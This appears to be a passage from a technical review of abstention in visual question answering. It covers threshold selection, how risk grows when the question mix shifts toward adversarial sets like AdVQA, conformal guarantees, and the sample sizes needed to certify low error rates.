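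Methods that query the answering model again cost much more. Khan and Fu's method with five new questions needs six calls in total, and FESTA needs at least 17 with the recommended minimum of 16 altered inputs. At the same price per call, these would cost about $11 and $31 per 100 questions, though short answers would cost less. ReCoVERR with Pixel-Reasoner added about $0.80 per 100 questions, over 100 times as much as SIEVES, even though Pixel-Reasoner is far cheaper to run than the commercial models.

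The simplest way to use extra calls is to ask the same question five times and count how often the answers agree. This costs $9.83 per 100 questions. On V* Bench, a set of 191 questions about small details, it let o3 answer 81.3% of questions at 5% risk, compared with 23.1% with SIEVES. But on HR-Bench, a larger set of high-resolution images, neither Pixel-Reasoner nor o3 could answer any questions at 1% risk with this method, because too many unanimous answers were wrong.

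Weighting each of the five answers by its SIEVES score raised average coverage on HR-Bench at 1% risk to 17.8%, with less than half a percent of extra overhead. Rodriguez and Rohrbach collected only one answer per question on AdVQA, so they could not test this weighting there.

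## Setting the abstention threshold and checking it under shift

An operator must choose a threshold in advance, usually on questions like those in the training data, and keep it while users' questions change. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside labeled questions that neither the model nor its selector has learned from.
2. Sort the model's answers to them by confidence.
3. Choose the lowest threshold that keeps risk within the limit. An operator who has a price for mistakes instead of a limit chooses the threshold with the highest effective reliability.
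4. Apply that threshold unchanged to new questions.

### When the questions stay the same

Wieczorek and colleagues checked this procedure within VQAv2 for three models, each trained or sampled in four ways. Average risk on the test questions was between 0.77% and 1.23% with a 1% target, and between 5.10% and 5.30% with a 5% target. On NLVR2, a much smaller dataset, risk ranged from 0.33% to 0.90% with a 0.5% target.

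Chance explains much of this spread. The larger BEiT-3 accepts about a third of the roughly 22,000 validation questions, so a risk of 1% means about 70 mistakes. That count typically varies by about eight between samples of this size, or 0.12 percentage points of risk. Averaging over training runs does not remove this variation, because every run uses the same validation questions.

The procedure also tends to allow slightly too much risk. It picks the largest coverage that meets the limit, so it favors thresholds at which the model happens to make few mistakes on the validation questions. This may be why none of the 24 average risks for the 5% and 10% targets on VQAv2 fell below its target. The largest excess was only 0.43 percentage points, so thresholds carry over well to new questions of the same kind.

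### When the mix of questions changes

Suppose that a share π of users' questions is hard and the rest are ordinary. At the frozen threshold, the system accepts a share C₁ of the ordinary questions with risk R₁, and a share C₂ of the hard ones with risk R₂. The overall risk is the average of R₁ and R₂, weighted by how many questions of each kind the system answers:

R = [ (1 − π) C₁R₁ + π C₂R₂ ] / [ (1 − π) C₁ + π C₂ ].

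Even if nothing changes within either group, R changes with π. Suppose the system accepts 30% of ordinary questions at 1% risk and 10% of hard questions at 20% risk. For 10,000 questions, the results are:

| Share of hard questions | Ordinary: accepted, wrong | Hard: accepted, wrong | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,000, 30 | 0, 0 | 30% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 2,700, 27 | 100, 20 | 28% | 1.7% |
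| 50% | 1,500, 15 | 500, 100 | 20% | 5.8% |

The system abstains on 90% of the hard questions, but the few it answers raise the risk almost sixfold when half of the questions are hard. Coverage also falls, so an operator who sees coverage but not mistakes might think the system has become safer.

Results from Dancette and colleagues allow the same calculation for AdVQA. With a threshold set for 1% risk on VQAv2, OFA-Large with a Learning from Your Peers (LYP) selector answered 32.8% of VQAv2 test questions at 0.99% risk, and 30.2% of a mixture of 90% VQAv2 and 10% AdVQA questions at 1.47% risk. Subtracting the expected number of VQAv2 answers from the mixture's total leaves about 330 accepted answers to the 5,008 AdVQA questions. About 76 of these were wrong, a risk of roughly 23%. Random variation in which VQAv2 questions entered the mixture could easily change the 330 by 75 or more, but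 the risk on accepted AdVQA answers was clearly far above 1%. At these rates, overall risk would reach about 4.7% if half of the questions came from AdVQA.

### Why better models can lose more

Dancette and colleagues observe that the better a model does on VQAv2, the more it loses when its threshold must also work on AdVQA. This table shows effective reliability at a cost of 100 per wrong answer, with LYP selectors and thresholds chosen on VQAv2:

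| Share from AdVQA | CLIP-ViL | OFA-Base | OFA-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.74 | 16.30 | 18.78 |
| 10% | 7.12 | 10.88 | 10.34 |
| 33% | 3.40 | −2.81 | −12.91 |
| 50% | −0.04 | −11.27 | −29.46 |
| 67% | −0.89 | −20.65 | −44.52 |

A score below zero is worse than never answering. Of the 17 combinations of model and confidence method in these experiments, 16 scored below zero with 33% AdVQA, and all 17 did with 50%. With this penalty for wrong answers, very few mistakes are enough to make a score negative. OFA-Large scored −44.52 with wrong answers to at most about 1% of the questions.

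OFA-Large loses more partly because it answers more questions. At the threshold for 1% risk, it accepts 33% of VQAv2 questions, compared with 17% for CLIP-ViL. By the same subtraction as before, the AdVQA questions in the 10% mixture added about 76 mistakes for OFA-Large and about 23 for CLIP-ViL.

The pattern also depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Between the first and last rows, OFA-Large loses 51 points and CLIP-ViL loses 27 at a penalty of 10, but at a penalty of 1 they lose 31 and 33. Three models, one of a different design, are too few to establish a general rule, but the results do show that an operator who switches to a more accurate model needs to test the new threshold on shifted questions too.

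### A frozen threshold for o3

Rodriguez and Rohrbach tested a threshold under a larger change, in which both the questions and the answering model differed. They chose the threshold on 3,695 of Pixel-Reasoner's answers to multiple-choice questions about photographs, then applied it to o3's answers on five other test sets. With a penalty of 2 per wrong answer, SIEVES scored 14.26 on AdVQA and the plain selector scored 8.40.

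Answering every question would have beaten both. The scores are in percent, and each answer counts as either fully right or fully wrong, so o3's accuracy of 72.4% means that 27.6% of its answers were wrong. Without abstention, it would score 72.4 − 2 × 27.6 = 17.2. (This calculation would not work with ordinary VQA accuracy, because a partly right answer earns credit and carries no penalty.)

The same calculation gives very different results for the other sets. MME-RealWorld-Lite contains questions about high-resolution images such as satellite pictures, traffic scenes and diagrams.

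| Test set | o3's accuracy | Answering everything | Plain selector | SIEVES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* Bench | 85.9% | 57.7 | 6.5 | 15.6 |
| HR-Bench | 82.0% | 46.0 | 10.4 | 17.9 |
| AdVQA | 72.4% | 17.2 | 8.4 | 14.3 |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite | 58.7% | −23.9 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| VizWiz | 46.9% | −59.3 | 1.9 | 6.3 |
| Average | 69.2% | 7.5 | 6.6 | 12.2 |

If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 2 and abstaining scores 0, an answer is worth giving when its chance of being right is above two thirds. This threshold was too strict on easy sets such as V* Bench, where SIEVES accepted only 18% of o3's answers, although about 84% of the ones it rejected were right. It was useful on hard sets such as VizWiz, where o3 is wrong more than half the time, and turned a large loss there into a small gain.

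The excess abstention may be partly because SIEVES scores o3's answers lower than Pixel-Reasoner's. On V* Bench, correct answers with well-placed crops scored an average of 0.48 for o3 and 0.54 for Pixel-Reasoner. A threshold set on Pixel-Reasoner's scores would then reject too many of o3's answers, even though o3 is more accurate.

A better threshold would have raised the score on AdVQA. SIEVES can accept 84.9% of o3's answers at 25% risk, which would score at least 84.9 × (0.75 − 2 × 0.25) = 21.2, more than answering everything. The 84.9% figure may come from a different training checkpoint, and finding the threshold would require labeled AdVQA questions. But the imperfect ranking lowered the score more than the threshold did, since perfect abstention would score 72.4.

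A cost of 2 is also unusually favorable to answering everything. On AdVQA, answering everything scores below zero once the cost exceeds about 2.6. At a cost of 4 it would score −38.0, compared with 5.1 for SIEVES. At a cost of 100, however, SIEVES scored −15.3, because about 17 of its 190 accepted answers were wrong. Rodriguez and Rohrbach say that these results do not establish that risk is controlled on out-of-distribution data.

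The comparison on AdVQA also depends on the answering model. Averaged over Pixel-Reasoner, o3 and Gemini-3-Pro, with a penalty of 2 for each wrong answer, SIEVES scored 14.4 and the plain selector 9.1, while answering every question would score 11.9.

### Removing visual evidence

In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) kept the questions the same and removed part of the evidence. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 300 multiple-choice questions about videos and stated a confidence for each answer. It saw up to 18 frames of each video in one condition and 6 in the other.

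With 18 frames, raising the threshold cut the error rate from 23.6% at 98.7% coverage to 9.4% at 63.7% coverage. With 6 frames, the higher threshold still gave an error rate of about 9%, but coverage fell to 53.7%. Ortiz concludes that confidence does not properly track the available evidence, since median confidence was 0.9 with both 18 and 6 frames. Confidence taken from token probabilities behaved similarly.

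The result is more encouraging for an operator than that conclusion suggests, because the system abstained more often when it had less evidence and the error rate on accepted answers hardly changed. This could easily fail to show up in the median, because models tend to state confidence in round numbers and a third of the questions were descriptive and could be answered from a single frame. But only about 160 answers passed the threshold with 6 frames, so the true error rate could plausibly be between 5% and 15%.

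Missing frames also differ from AdVQA's questions because a model may be able to tell that it has seen too little of a video, whereas AdVQA's photographs are complete and its questions look ordinary.

### What guarantees assume

Some methods come with a mathematical guarantee. Conformal prediction returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. With 99 labeled calibration questions, it works as follows:

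1. For each question, subtract the probability the model gives to the right answer from 1.
2. Sort these scores and take the 90th smallest.
3. For a new question, return every answer whose own score is no higher than that value.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.7, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.3. The guarantee holds because the new question's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

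That reasoning requires exchangeability, meaning every ordering of the calibration questions and the new one is equally likely. Questions drawn at random from one source are exchangeable, but a new AdVQA question is not exchangeable with calibration questions from VQAv2.

Conformal prediction also does not directly limit risk on accepted answers. Suppose a system answers only when the prediction set contains a single answer, which happens for 20% of questions. The guarantee allows the set to miss the right answer on 10% of all questions. If all those misses occurred in single-answer sets, half of the system's answers would be wrong. Ortiz notes that such guarantees hold on average over questions, not for a particular answer.

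Conformal risk control extends the method to other kinds of loss, including wrong accepted answers. If E of n calibration questions receive a wrong accepted answer, the method chooses a threshold for which

(E + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ r.

With 1,999 questions and a limit r of 0.5%, the system may answer up to nine incorrectly. The limit again applies to all questions, including those on which the system abstains, so if it answers only a tenth of them, up to 5% of its answers may be wrong. The method requires a loss that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. Risk on accepted answers can rise, so the method cannot be applied to it in the same way.

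Ortiz also points to work that extends selective classification to covariate and label shift. Under covariate shift, some questions become more common, but the right answer to any given image and question stays the same. The operator can then give each calibration question the weight

w(x) = p_use(x) / p_cal(x),

which is how much more common it is in use than in the calibration set. If questions about signs make up 10% of 1,000 calibration questions but 50% of users' questions, each gets a weight of 5 and every other question about 0.56. The 1,000 questions then carry only as much information as about 360 with equal weights.

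This correction requires accurate weights and a calibration set that includes every kind of question users ask. Both requirements are hard to meet for AdVQA. Accurate weights depend on distinguishing AdVQA questions from VQAv2 questions, and some AdVQA questions may have no close counterpart in VQAv2. Basing the weights on confidence alone would not help, because answers with a confidence of 0.9 are correct less often on AdVQA than on VQAv2.

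Label shift means that some answers become more common while the questions with a given answer stay the same. AdVQA has more numerical answers than VQAv2, but its counting questions are also harder, so correcting for answer frequency would not be enough.

A simpler safeguard is to choose a threshold that keeps risk within the limit in every group. In the two-group formula, overall risk is a weighted average of the group risks and cannot exceed the largest of them, so this threshold also keeps risk within the limit for any mix of those groups. The operator needs labeled questions from each group but does not need to know π. The drawbacks are that the hardest group determines the threshold and that the safeguard does not cover new kinds of questions.

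### How many answers a strict limit needs

A low observed risk means little if it comes from a few answers. If the true risk were 1%, the chance of seeing no mistakes in n independent answers would be 0.99ⁿ. To support a risk below 1% with 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

The tester therefore needs 299 accepted answers without a mistake, and more if there are any mistakes:

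| Mistakes found | Accepted answers needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 5 | 1,049 |

Only answered questions count towards these numbers. A system that answers 30% of questions must be tested on about 1,000 to produce 299 answers, and one that answers 3% must be tested on about 10,000, the size of AdVQA's whole validation set. Even with a threshold fixed in advance, the ten or so answers that Gemini-3-Pro could give at 1% risk on AdVQA would support only an upper bound of 26% on its risk.

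Passing such a test also depends partly on luck. A system with a true risk of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of giving 299 answers without a mistake. If the test instead uses 1,049 answers and allows up to five mistakes, the system's chance of passing rises to 57%.

The calculation assumes the tester fixed the threshold beforehand. Trying 20 thresholds on the same answers gives 20 chances to pass by luck. One simple correction divides the 5% by 20, which raises the requirement from 299 mistake-free answers to 597.

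Answers must also be independent, but AdVQA's validation set has two questions per photograph, and a model that misreads a photograph may get both wrong. Using only one question per photograph avoids this dependence. The tester must also decide in advance what counts as a mistake, because VQA accuracy gives partial credit.

### Errors in the labels

Wrong labels matter more as the risk limit becomes stricter. Let e be the true share of accepted answers that are wrong, a the share of right answers marked wrong, and b the share of wrong answers marked right. The measured risk is then

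e(1 − b) + (1 − e)a.

If e and a are both 0.5% and b is zero, the measured risk is about 1%, twice the true risk. If a is 1%, even a system that makes no mistakes has a measured risk of 1%. Errors in the other direction make the measured risk too low. If a is zero and b is 10%, a true risk of 1.1% is measured as 0.99%.

Partial credit has a similar effect. If one in ten accepted answers earns 0.9 because only three annotators gave it, and the rest earn 1, the risk is already 1%, even though a reader may consider every answer acceptable.

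Whitehead and colleagues' hand check of penalized answers suggests that unfair penalties were uncommon on VQAv2, but checking only answers marked wrong cannot find wrong answers that were marked right. A small sample of the answers marked right is not enough either, because finding no mistakes in 299 of them would still be consistent with an error rate of almost 1%. If there are only about 1,000 accepted answers, it is better to have reviewers check them all without seeing the original marks.

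### What a sound evaluation should report

An evaluation of abstention under shift should report:

- which questions and which model's answers the researchers used to choose the threshold, and how many of those answers it accepted
- coverage and risk at that threshold for ordinary and shifted questions separately, so that readers can calculate the risk for their own mix
- coverage at the same risk limit with a threshold chosen on the test set, which helps distinguish a poor ranking from a badly placed threshold
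- effective reliability at several costs, alongside the scores for answering everything and answering nothing
- the number of accepted answers and mistakes in each group, a 95% upper limit on risk, and the variation between training runs
- ECE for each group, with the bins used, if people will see the confidence values
- the rule for marking answers, and how the risk changed after reviewers checked the labels.
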